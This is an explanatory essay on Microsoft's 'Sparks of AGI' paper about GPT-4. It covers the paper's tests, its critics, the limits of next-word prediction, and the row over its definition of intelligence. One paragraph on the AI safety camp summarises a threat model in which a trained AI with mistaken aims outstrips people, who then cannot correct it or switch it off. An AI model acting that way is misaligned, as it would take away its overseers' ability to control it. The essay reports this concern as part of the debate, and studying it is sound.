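# The claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence, and how it was received

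## The paper, the model and the two camps that read it

On 22 March 2023, fourteen Microsoft researchers posted a 155-page preprint (a paper released before peer review) titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4*. The first author, Sébastien Bubeck, was a machine-learning theorist who led the company's Machine Learning Foundations group. GPT-4 was a language model from OpenAI, to which Microsoft had committed billions of dollars. OpenAI had released it to the public eight days earlier, but Bubeck's team had been using an earlier version for months. They argued that one could reasonably regard that version as an early, still incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

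Within three weeks, one group had cited the Sparks paper in a call to halt the training of larger models, and another had ridiculed the paper's claim as hype.

### What GPT-4 was, and what people meant by AGI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values that developers fit to an enormous body of text. During training, the software hides the next word of a passage (strictly, the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one), has the network compute which words are likely to follow, and adjusts the values so that the right word would have scored slightly higher. To produce text, the network computes a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. David Kestenbaum, in This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio programme of June 2023, compared this to a phone that suggests "late" when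 someone types that they are going to be home. A mistake therefore becomes part of the text from which the model continues. Bubeck pointed this out in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview from the month of the paper, and added that GPT-4 would then produce more errors to justify the first.

That procedure isn't designed specifically to teach law or biology. Yet OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. Much of the astonishment in the Sparks paper, and much of the suspicion it met, comes from the gap between the simple training task and results like these.

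Next-word training produces a base model, whose answers may be far from what the user wanted. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use people's ratings of the model's answers to steer it towards helpful replies and away from forbidden ones. OpenAI says the model's abilities come mainly from the first stage. RLHF did not raise exam scores, and it lowered them unless developers actively worked to prevent this.

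OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it or how its training data was put together. The company cited competition and safety as reasons. Without access to the training data, outsiders could not look up whether it included a given test question or something close to it.

By 2023, people used the term "AGI" for a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, as opposed to "narrow" systems that play Go or tell cats from dogs. There was no agreed definition, but many commercial laboratories named AGI as their goal, which Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed among the reasons for alarm. The term had a poor reputation among academics. Bubeck said that before he used GPT-4 he had thought of AGI as an "unachievable dream" and had wondered what the phrase meant. Afterwards he thought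 of it quite concretely, as a system that can take up any topic, reason about it, use tools and deal with people. He accepted his interviewer's suggestion that this was AGI in lower case, since GPT-4 kept no memory from one session to the next and could not easily learn new concepts.

AGI in this sense refers to what a system can do and does not imply that it feels anything. In 2022, Google had fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, after he said publicly that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The Microsoft team did not claim that GPT-4 was sentient.

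### From a private demonstration to the front pages

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. In September, according to This American Life, visitors demonstrated it at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, watched it pick the right answer to a school biology question and then explain the answer correctly. He was sceptical, and a little worried that Microsoft was putting so much money into the technology. A limited number of staff then got access under non-disclosure agreements. They could not discuss the model with anyone else, so a small group met on Fridays in a conference room to compare what they had seen.

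The sources agree on the timing but describe the purpose of the work differently. In *First Contact*, a chapter of his book on AI in medicine, Lee wrote that he had used the model, then codenamed Davinci3, for more than six months before its release, and that the two companies had asked him to find out what it could mean for healthcare. BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) described the Sparks paper as the result of observations that Bubeck's group made while integrating GPT-4 with Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In Kestenbaum's account, colleagues set out to learn whether the model was intelligent. These accounts can all be true, since several people had access for different reasons, but they mean that the paper grew out of product work as well as curiosity.

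Members of the public were using an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023. Microsoft had opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot on 7 February, but the company's vice president Yusuf Mehdi did not confirm until the day of GPT-4's release that the chatbot had been running on the model for five weeks, GeekWire reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played GPT-4 down, telling people it was "still flawed, still limited" and seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it (Fortune, 2023).

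The preprint followed on 22 March. Some accounts date it to April, probably because the team posted revised versions on 12 and 13 April and many citations carry those dates. BigDATAwire had already covered it on 30 March.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its footnotes cite the Sparks paper as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive". The institute dates the letter 22 March, the day the preprint appeared, but it became widely known about a week later. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. On 7 April the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna recorded an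 episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, on GPT-4's launch and the "fantastical claim" of general intelligence. They also took on the pause letter in that episode (Bender and Hanna, 2023).

Cade Metz of the *New York Times* brought the paper to general readers with a report on 16 May. Without it, the argument might have stayed among specialists. Metz called Microsoft the first major technology company to publish such a bold claim, and included interviews with Lee and Bubeck as well as objections from university researchers. He also reported that Microsoft had reorganised parts of its research labs around the idea and that Bubeck would run one of the new groups. The *Khaleej Times* reprinted the report. Bubeck left for OpenAI in 2024.

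### Microsoft's money and the version it tested

Metz put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13 billion, the figure that most accounts of the affair repeat. The partnership began with $1 billion in 2019, according to O'Brien (2023) in *Microsoft announces major investment in artificial intelligence startup OpenAI*. A second investment followed in 2021, and on 23 January 2023, two months before the Sparks paper, OpenAI (2023) announced a third, which it described only as "multi-year, multi-billion dollar". Microsoft did not state the total until late 2024, when it disclosed "total funding commitments of $13 billion" in a quarterly filing, as GeekWire reported.

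By March 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had paid only part of it. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025) quotes a later filing in which Microsoft put the amount funded by 30 September 2025 at $11.6 billion. Either way, the paper's authors worked for OpenAI's most important backer, which was already using GPT-4 to promote its search engine. That is a reason to examine their evidence closely, though it does not show whether the evidence is good.

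The paper's claims were difficult to check because the team had worked with a model that nobody outside could use. The released GPT-4 could in principle take images as well as text, although OpenAI at first offered the public only text. Microsoft's version handled text alone. "It is just text in text out," the team member Ece Kamar recalled objecting when Bubeck told her that it could make pictures, which it did by writing drawing code. Microsoft's version had also not yet been tuned to discourage hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Metz concluded that outside experts could not verify the paper's claims, and Microsoft told him that the public system was less powerful than the one its researchers had tested.

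That last statement is convenient for Microsoft, since it lets the company explain away any failure to reproduce a result. It is also plausible, given OpenAI's remark that RLHF tends to lower exam performance. The early version was probably not a raw base model either. In one exchange Lee read on the radio, it ended its answer by asking whether he had any follow-up questions, which suggests it had already been trained for conversation. How far it differed from the public GPT-4 on any particular test remains unknown. OpenAI has since retired the public model too, from ChatGPT in 2025 and from its API in October 2026.

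### The ethics camp and the safety camp

Two groups of researchers and campaigners had been arguing about language models, and often with each other, well before GPT-4.

People in the AI ethics camp put present harms first. They worried that models reproduced the prejudices in their training text, that the workers who labeled and filtered the data were badly paid, and that a few companies were gaining money and influence by using other people's writing. Many thought talk of AGI was part of the problem, because it made products sound more powerful than they were and drew attention away from the companies selling them. Much of their research appeared at FAccT, the annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Another center for this work was the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google and where Hanna was director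 of research.

Their reference point on language models was a FAccT 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, with Mitchell using a joke pseudonym. The four asked whether ever larger models were worth their drawbacks. They argued that training used a great deal of energy, and that the web text used for it was too vast to document or vet and over-represented the views of people who already dominate the internet. They also warned that readers would assume a system that wrote fluently understood what it wrote. "Stochastic" means governed by probabilities. A stochastic parrot, in their usage, is a system that strings words together according to how words tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. By 2023 the phrase had become shorthand for the view that LLMs do not understand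 anything, which directly contradicted what Bubeck's team believed they had seen.

The paper became famous partly because of a dispute with Google, which employed Gebru and Mitchell and objected to the paper before publication. Gebru left in December 2020. She said the company had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page, where Bender collects press coverage, lists stories in eight languages, the earliest from that December, three months before the conference. To many in the camp, the episode showed how a company that sells the technology treats critical research, and two years later they were reading a flattering paper from another such company.

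The AI safety camp feared that people would lose control of AI. Developers train an LLM rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot be certain what aims or habits it has acquired. If such a system surpassed people at planning, persuasion and programming, and its aims were even somewhat wrong, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Some in this camp thought that human extinction was a realistic outcome. Their standard books included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Their main organisations included the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* lists the interviews its researchers gave about the letter, including one in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained why he had signed. People with these fears saw evidence that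 general ability was arriving early as bad news and a reason to act.

These groupings are loose, as documents from that spring show. The Future of Life Institute's letter supported its warning about "profound risks" with a footnote that cites Bostrom and Russell and lists *Stochastic Parrots* first. In the institute's newsletter of 31 March, Akhil named bias, discrimination, intellectual property theft and environmental damage among the harms that justified a pause, and complained that laboratories were cutting ethics staff as well as safety staff. Despite the citation, Bender called the letter "hype disguised as criticism". Scientific American reported the same complaint from other AI ethicists, who thought the letter made the technology seem more powerful than it was.

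Many people who took a position on GPT-4 belonged to neither camp. Bubeck came from the mathematics of machine learning. Grady Booch, who signed the pause letter, is a software engineer. Alison Gopnik, whom Metz interviewed, is a psychologist at Berkeley. She objected to treating AI and humans as contestants in a game show.

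## What the Microsoft team argued and what it tested

Gopnik's objection applies directly to the Sparks paper, because Bubeck's team made its case by comparing GPT-4 with people. The researchers gave the model tasks that require intelligence in a person, judged its answers against what people and older models could do, and drew a conclusion about what sort of system it was.

### The argument, and the weaker claim inside it

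The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is a very general ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. (The team took this list from a 1994 definition.)
2. GPT-4 shows many of these abilities, in fields as far apart as mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology.
3. It shows them on new and difficult tasks, without special prompting, and at close to human level.
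4. One can therefore reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, still incomplete version of AGI.

The researchers also made the more modest claim that GPT-4 belonged to a new group of models, along with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, that were more general than earlier AI. The Decoder, a news site, took this to be the key message. The claim is much easier to defend, and someone could accept it while thinking that AGI was centuries away or a confused idea. Sharick (2023) took roughly this position in *Paper Review*, a set of slides from Temple University. He agreed that GPT-4 could do more things, and do them better, but did not think it did them in an intelligent way. He also believed that the design of LLMs would prevent them from ever becoming AGI.

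The team could go from calling GPT-4 "more general than before" to calling it "early AGI" only if its missing abilities could be added to what was already there. The researchers were open about how much was missing. They wrote that GPT-4 did not come close to doing everything a person can do, and that they were not crediting it with goals of its own. They weren't sure how well it could plan. It could pick things up within a session, but it arguably could not learn from experience, because its parameters stayed fixed after training. Their own description of AGI includes both planning and learning from experience, at or above human level. GPT-4 wasn't AGI by that standard, so the claim depends entirely on the words "early" and "incomplete".

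The Decoder cited psychologist Gary Marcus's 2012 remark about Geoffrey Hinton's neural networks that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. If GPT-4 was such a ladder, the modest claim was true and the bold one was false.

Bubeck thought people asked too much of the term AGI. He told Microsoft Research's interviewer that he would consider GPT-4 to be AGI without qualification if it had memory and the ability to learn. He saw no reason a general intelligence should need a body. He also did not think it had to cope with every possible environment or do so in the best possible way, since people do neither. He was less sure whether it needed motives of its own.

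In the paper, the researchers also tried to shift the burden of proof. They hoped that a reader who suspected GPT-4 was only improvising, without any real understanding, would finish the paper wondering how much more there is to understanding than improvisation. They added that perhaps the only real test was whether a system could produce new knowledge, such as a new mathematical theorem, which LLMs could not yet do. Bubeck imagined a future GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, in a form that a computer could check but no human could follow.

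### Why the researchers wrote their own questions

Machine-learning researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Bubeck thought these had become almost irrelevant. GPT-4 found most of them too easy, and it might have met the questions in training, since his team did not know exactly what data OpenAI had used. Google had put an identifying code into BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, as a safeguard against this. GPT-4 knew the code, and Bubeck concluded that it had seen the entire collection. (Strictly speaking, this shows only that some text containing the code had got into the training data.)

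Exams for people were misleading in a different way. GPT-4 passed practice interviews for software jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and in the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the website that offered it. But an employer can assume that a human candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, but not that GPT-4 will. Other tasks, such as writing a film review, had no single right answer, so a response that differed from the answer key could be worse or better.

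So the team worked more like psychologists. They made up problems that they thought nobody had put online, and followed the answers with variations and further questions. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician in the group, explained why the follow-up mattered with a story about his wife, a psychologist. She was with him when a mathematics professor described some research, and she amused herself by replying with a technical phrase she had picked up at home. The phrase was exactly right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan told This American Life that he had thought of language models as bluffers of this kind, who would give themselves away if the conversation went on long enough. He gave up that idea after long mathematical conversations with GPT-4.

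People remember the examples the team invented, but the researchers also used standard tests. They ran GPT-4 on two collections of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. They also reported scores of about 80% on the multiple-choice part of each step of the US medical licensing exam and over 70% on the multiple-choice bar exam.

### A rhyming proof, a unicorn and nine eggs

One of the team's earliest requests was for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. In Euclid's classic proof, you multiply together any finite list of primes and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. But every whole number above 1 is divisible by at least one prime, so the list must have left one out. For example, the list 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211, which is a prime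 that wasn't on the list.

GPT-4's answer impressed Bubeck as both mathematics and verse. "What is going on?" he remembered thinking, according to the Khaleej Times. But the answer is probably the weakest of the well-known examples as evidence of reasoning. Euclid's proof is in many textbooks, so GPT-4 only had to put a familiar argument into rhyme. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, a *New Yorker* article from March 2024, used a poem about primes to illustrate the view that language models "mix and match" what they have read. He thought GPT-4 had put that view in doubt, but his reason was how it played chess. With the right prompts it could beat about half of ranked players, and he doubted that it was copying moves from books.

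Bubeck's team regarded combining knowledge from different fields as a key measure of intelligence, and they chose combinations that nobody was likely to have tried. They asked for a program that would draw random pictures in the style of the painter Kandinsky, and for a letter from Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president. GPT-4 managed these too. The letter was surely new, but the two sides disagree about whether writing it takes anything beyond very skilful blending, and more letters of this kind would not settle that disagreement.

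The unicorn drawing is better evidence. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to make figures for their papers. A TikZ program describes shapes and where to put them, so GPT-4 had to place every part of the animal without seeing the picture. The result had an oval body and head, rectangles for legs, small squares for hooves, a mane and a small yellow triangle for a horn. The drawing was crude, but Bubeck thought it showed that GPT-4 had the concept of a unicorn and could put one together from its parts. Earlier networks could tell a cat from a dog, but tiny changes to a photograph could make them fail, and researchers took this as a sign that the networks had never grasped what a cat was.

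Ece Kamar first thought that GPT-4 had memorised a pink unicorn from somewhere. To test this, the researchers deleted the horn from the code and turned the animal to face the other way. They gave the altered code to GPT-4 in a new session, explained that it was meant to draw a unicorn, and asked for a horn. GPT-4 put it on the head. A program recited from memory would have had the horn in its old position, so the model had to identify from the changed code which shape was the head and where its top was.

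This doesn't rule out every kind of borrowing, since GPT-4 could have learned from code for other animals. Bubeck's belief that there was no TikZ unicorn online began as a hunch that nobody would bother to make one. His team became sure of it after further experiments, but they couldn't look through the training data. In a similar test, they had GPT-4 draw a person by combining the shapes of the letters Y, O and H. GPT-4 did less well with music. It could write valid tunes in a text notation called ABC, and to some extent explain and change them, but it could not produce any nontrivial harmony.

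The team also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile is stable. ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and then putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 began with the book, because it was flat and sturdy. It laid the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, to spread the weight, then added the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, which went on the bottle cap. Bubeck was delighted and called this "absolutely the right answer". It seemed to David Kestenbaum, who reported on the tests for This American Life, that the model had grasped that eggs are fragile and roundish and that books are flat, and had worked out that nine eggs can make a square, although nobody had programmed any of this into it.

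GPT-4's order is sensible and far better than ChatGPT's, but not all of the reasoning is sound. According to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*, GPT-4's answer was to stand the nail on its flat head with the point up, on the grounds that the sharp tip would stop it from rolling or sliding off. A tip that points at the ceiling can't stop anything from sliding. If the nail stays up, it is because of the flat head. The instruction was right but the reason was wrong, which is a problem in a test of whether GPT-4 understood how objects behave.

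### Tools and other people's minds

A language model produces only text, so it "uses a tool" by writing a command for other software to carry out. The user describes the available commands in the prompt, such as a web search or a calculation. When the model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. GPT-4 could send emails, manage a calendar and look things up this way, although it had no special training for these jobs.

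Bubeck found it most remarkable that GPT-4 could use new tools. He could invent a set of commands, explain in ordinary English what each one did, and have GPT-4 solve a problem with them, which is hard to explain by memory. But a prompt that lists commands makes GPT-4 quite likely to produce one of them, and GPT-4 did need a prompt that told it tools were available. It was also poor at deciding when to use them, and would search for the name of a capital city that it could have given without searching. In one test the team described commands that worked in reverse, and GPT-4 used them as if they worked normally.

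In the test that kept Peter Lee awake at night, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves it to a box and then leaves for work. The question was what everyone thinks when they come back. GPT-4 answered that John would expect to find the cat in the basket and Mark would expect it in the box. It added that the cat thought it was in the box, and that the box and the basket thought nothing, since they weren't sentient. To get John's belief right, you have to keep track of what he saw as well as where the cat is. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and children take some years to develop it.

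Lee had picked a fairly famous puzzle, so GPT-4's training data may well have included similar ones. The team also tried more realistic scenes and rated the model's theory of mind as very advanced. They thought it did better than earlier models when a situation involved several people. Bubeck said he couldn't tell it from an adult, and that he had learned something when he once asked it for advice about an argument with his wife. It is less clear how big an advance this was. Kestenbaum told radio listeners that ChatGPT could not make sense of such questions, but Bubeck cited a recent paper that put ChatGPT at roughly the level of a seven-year-old.

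### Where GPT-4 went wrong

The researchers looked for failures as well as successes, and they found many failures in mathematics. GPT-4 also had some impressive successes. Given a word problem about a changing population, it found the right expression for the yearly change, turned this into a pair of equations and solved them, while ChatGPT failed in several attempts. The team concluded that GPT-4 was good at choosing how to solve a problem, but that it often made mistakes in routine calculation and was poor at checking its own steps. They judged it far from an expert and unable to do mathematical research.

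They also reported that when they pointed out errors, the conversation often got worse, with GPT-4 contradicting itself and its arguments becoming less coherent. This fits poorly with Eldan's change of mind, because he had expected a bluffer to become incoherent in a long conversation, and according to his own paper GPT-4 often did so when the subject was mathematics. He may have chosen to give the good conversations more weight than the bad ones, which isn't unreasonable if the question is what the model can do at its best.

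GPT-4 also made things up. When asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle airport, it said gate C2, but the restaurant was at B3. When GPT-4 invented something in a summary, a second copy of the model could usually catch it by comparing the summary with the original text. The team did not know how to fix mistakes like the one about the airport, where there was no original text to check against.

The researchers were most interested in failures that seemed to come from the way GPT-4 produced its answers. One of their examples was 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, which is 13,224 + 27,946 = 41,170. A person would write down the two products and then add them. A model that answers straight away has to begin with the leading digits, "41", which are the sum of 13, 27 and the 1 carried over from 224 + 946. It therefore has to do both multiplications and the addition internally before it writes anything.

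The team then told GPT-4 to think step by step and write down all the intermediate steps before giving the result. Accuracy on sums of this form rose to 100% when the numbers were between 1 and 40, and to 90% when they were between 1 and 200. Accuracy improved because once the model has written down "13,224", it no longer has to work out the product and use it at the same moment. GPT-4 could evidently multiply well enough if it wrote down its working. Bubeck noted that it still sometimes left out a step and carried on as if the step had not been necessary.

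Other problems required planning ahead. Bubeck gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left to make the total 106. The total must rise by 14, or two more sevens, so the 4 must become a 6. Newport wrote on his website that GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. It also failed at a version of the Towers of Hanoi that took only five moves. In this puzzle, the player moves disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

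GPT-4 also had to write a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order, with both lines making sense. This isn't hard if you plan the last line before writing the first. Newport spent less than a minute on his own attempt, which opens with "Darkness requires light" and closes with "Light requires Darkness". GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense in reverse, so it could no longer meet both requirements. It kept to the reversed word order and ended with "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

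### How much next-word prediction explains

The researchers blamed the poem's failure on a "local and greedy process" of choosing the next word. The model picks words that fit what it has already written, without planning where the text has to end up. They distinguished incremental tasks, in which each new sentence can bring the answer a little closer, from discontinuous ones, which need a sudden idea before any progress is possible. Writing down steps helps a great deal with a long sum, but the researchers thought it might not be enough for a discontinuous task. A user could tell GPT-4 to write the last line of the poem first, but the user would then be doing the planning.

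This explanation also accounts for why GPT-4 could rhyme, even though rhyming takes some looking ahead. A rhyme only has to fit a line or two, and GPT-4 handled local constraints like that well, but it had trouble with constraints that tied the beginning of a text to its end. Kamar said in her interview with Microsoft Research that GPT-4 was "not a planner yet", though it could reason through several steps and work towards a plan with a person.

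Newport drew a much stronger conclusion, writing that neither larger models nor different training could fix the problem. He reasoned that an LLM passes its input through its layers once, in one direction, and so cannot go back or try alternatives. A reader replied on his website that this was true of a single word but not of a whole answer, because the model runs again after every word and can write out a plan first and then follow it. The reader had the better argument. GPT-4 had already solved sums in several passes that it could not solve in one, and Newport's forecast has not held up.

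Bubeck himself suspected that next-word prediction might be a fine way to train an intelligent system, and that the problem was generating answers that way, with no chance to plan or revise. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, also distinguish training from generation, but their worry is nearly the opposite, that the training itself could be at fault. They cite the Sparks paper as one place where the criticism of next-word prediction had appeared informally, and they try to make that criticism precise.

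In principle, they point out, writing one word at a time is no restriction at all. The probability of any text is a product:

P(whole text) = P(first word) × P(second word, given the first) × P(third word, given the first two) × …

A perfect predictor would therefore write perfectly planned poems, because it would give a low probability to any first line that led to a bad ending. Real predictors make mistakes that accumulate, which is the usual complaint about generating text word by word. If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-word answer has an over 86% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But software that checks the answer and backtracks might repair these mistakes, provided that the model has learned to predict well.

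Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that training a model to predict the next word sometimes fails to teach it to plan ahead. They used a very simple maze in which several paths lead out from a central starting point and never meet, with the goal at the end of one of them. The model gets a list of all the connections and has to write out the route from the start to the goal. Only the first step is hard, because the model must choose the right path, which it could do easily by tracing back from the goal. During training, however, the model is always given the correct route so far when it predicts the next point, so after the first step it can succeed by looking up which point comes next in the list. It learns this shortcut, which works for almost the whole route, and gets very little help in learning to trace back from the goal. When it then has to solve a new maze by itself, it has no good way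 to choose the first step. Two kinds of neural network failed in this way, even on mazes like those they had trained on. In some settings, training them to predict several words at once solved the problem.

GPT-4's poem looks similar to Bachmann and Nagarajan's maze, since everything depended on a first line that the model had to choose with the ending in mind. But the cause may have been different, because the maze was built to isolate one mechanism and GPT-4 had learned from far more varied text.

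### Judging by eye

The team gained a lot by writing its own questions. A benchmark would probably not have included the unicorn's missing horn or shown how a poem can fail at its first line. But the researchers admitted in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal, and might not meet rigorous scientific standards.

The most obvious weakness is that a collection of striking examples can't give a success rate. One good answer about stacking eggs doesn't show how GPT-4 would do with a hundred other sets of objects. The people who invented the questions also judged the answers, and the one who asked for the unicorn was so moved by the result that he had trouble getting back to sleep. Bubeck said in his interview that GPT-4 was "absolutely superhuman" at coding, but the team wrote in the paper that it compared well with an average software engineer on short, focused programs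 and sometimes produced code that didn't run or didn't do what the user wanted. People who had seen the same evidence also disagreed about what it meant. Eldan called GPT-4 an intellectual being by his standards, then said that perhaps he didn't want to call it intelligent. Lee was still not willing to say that it truly understood.

Even in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, judging GPT-4's work by eye was difficult. The team presented one of its proofs in the paper as correct, but a reader said the proof was wrong in an online discussion shortly after the paper came out. The proof is about an unknown function g. For a given number x, GPT-4 took a number y for which g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy. It considered the case where g(x) is greater than x², and stated that g(y) must then be less than y². The reader called its reason for this "complete nonsense".

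Other readers filled in the gap. A square is never negative, so (x − y)² ≥ 0, which means that x² + y² ≥ 2xy. If g(y) were at least y², then g(x) + g(y) would be greater than x² + y², and therefore greater than 2xy, which contradicts the choice of y. GPT-4's statement was therefore true and could be proved in a couple of lines, but GPT-4 had left out the necessary inequality and muddled its symbols. The first reader changed their verdict from "incorrect" to "incomplete" but still suspected that GPT-4 had written the conclusion it needed and assumed there must be a contradiction.

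The reader also suggested improving such tests by giving the model two versions of each problem, one true and one made false by a small change, and asking it to prove each statement or find a counterexample. A model that only imitates the style of a proof would then "prove" some of the false statements.

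## What "general intelligence" meant and where the definition came from

The first version of the Sparks paper borrowed its definition of general intelligence from a statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that also compared the average IQs of black and white Americans. The Microsoft team soon removed the definition. Bender and Hanna later argued that the whole pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) rests on race science. Other researchers have since proposed their own definitions of AGI, and GPT-4's rating varies widely among them.

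### The 1994 statement

Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, wrote the statement during the row over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued, among other things, that genes probably accounted for part of the gap in average IQ between racial groups. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a 1997 reprint with a history of the text, explains that Gottfredson first offered the *Journal* an essay about misinformation on intelligence research. An editor turned it down but said he would consider a short statement if 10 to 15 experts signed it.

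She drafted a statement, showed it to half a dozen leaders in the field and invited 131 academics to sign it without changes. Fifty-two signed, 48 declined and 31 did not answer in time. Only seven of those who declined said the statement did not represent the mainstream, though four rejected the concept of general intelligence. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association who also declined, counted just ten experts on measurement among the signatories.

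The definition was the first of Gottfredson's 25 points, though the Sparks paper credited it to "a group of 52 psychologists", as if the 52 had met to define intelligence. After the abilities quoted in the paper, she added that intelligence is more than book learning or skill at tests, and that it reflects a broader capacity to make sense of one's surroundings. Her next point was that IQ tests measure it well. She also put the average IQ of white Americans at about 100 and of black Americans at about 85. She wrote that nobody had a definitive answer to why the averages differed, that most experts thought environment mattered, and that genetics "could be involved too". Mainstream science now regards the genetic explanation as discredited.

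In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, a podcast episode recorded on 7 April, Bender and Hanna (2023) described how Bender found the statement. She was skimming the end of the Sparks paper, where the team conceded that it might need a more robust definition of intelligence, and she looked up the reference. When she saw that the statement opened with *The Bell Curve*, she hoped it was the psychologists' rebuttal. She read the statement's lines on group averages aloud and called them "flat out racism".

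The two later told Bubeck what the statement contained. Bender and Hanna write in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an excerpt from their 2025 book *The AI Con*, that Bubeck and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition. The dates fit this account, since the team posted revised versions within a week of the podcast.

### The argument that AGI inherits eugenics

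Bender and Hanna gave Bubeck some credit for the change but did not think it solved the problem. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The team's source for the meaning of "intelligence" affirms that racial groups differ in average IQ.
2. That is no coincidence. The idea of intelligence as a single quantity by which one can rank people grew up with claims of racial hierarchy, and people have used it to justify inequality for more than a century.
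3. Anyone who sets out to build "general intelligence" relies on the same idea, so AGI is an unsound goal.

Gottfredson's statement affirms group differences, but Bender and Hanna overstate the point a little. Straight after describing what *The Bell Curve* claimed about race, they quote her as writing that genes do more than environment to create IQ differences. That line is about differences among individuals, and she warned elsewhere in the statement that the gaps between groups might have quite different causes. Her definition also doesn't depend on her points about race, since one can agree that intelligence involves reasoning, planning and learning from experience while rejecting everything she wrote about group averages.

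Whether general intelligence is inseparable from ranking depends on which sense of the term one means. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many explain this by a common factor called *g*. Gottfredson (1998), in *The General Intelligence Factor*, wrote that *g* explains most of the differences among individuals on such tests and that most intelligence experts used it as their working definition of intelligence. In this sense, general intelligence summarizes how people differ, so Bender and Hanna are right that ranking is part of the concept.

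Some psychologists reject *g*. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued that IQ tests reflect the values and conditions of the culture that produced them. Gopnik said there was no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning.

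The "general" in AGI came from AI research rather than psychology. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that researchers took up the term in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they thought their field had become too narrow. Deep Blue, for example, had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. "General" meant able to do many different kinds of tasks. A machine could be general in this sense even if Gopnik is right that human intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities. It is also unclear what *g* would mean for a single machine, because psychologists derive it by comparing many individuals.

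Bender and Hanna skip over this difference when they write that discussions of intelligence in people or machines are "race science all the way down". They also wrongly write that Bubeck's team had no other source to cite for a definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points to a survey from two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Hanna gave a more plausible explanation on the podcast, where she said she thought computer scientists tend to take whatever is convenient and looks scientific from a neighbouring field, without necessarily being committed to what comes with it.

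A bad history doesn't necessarily make the goal unsound. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were both eugenicists, but researchers who document racial discrimination still use the correlation and regression methods the two men developed.

Bender and Hanna reply that the idea is still tied to its history. Hanna said in 2025 that measuring intelligence and ranking people is a eugenicist project even when nobody involved holds eugenicist views. This is a better argument because it concerns what researchers do now. But one can assess a list of abilities without ranking people. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. Testing whether GPT-4 can find a unicorn's head in altered code does not show which people are cleverer than others.

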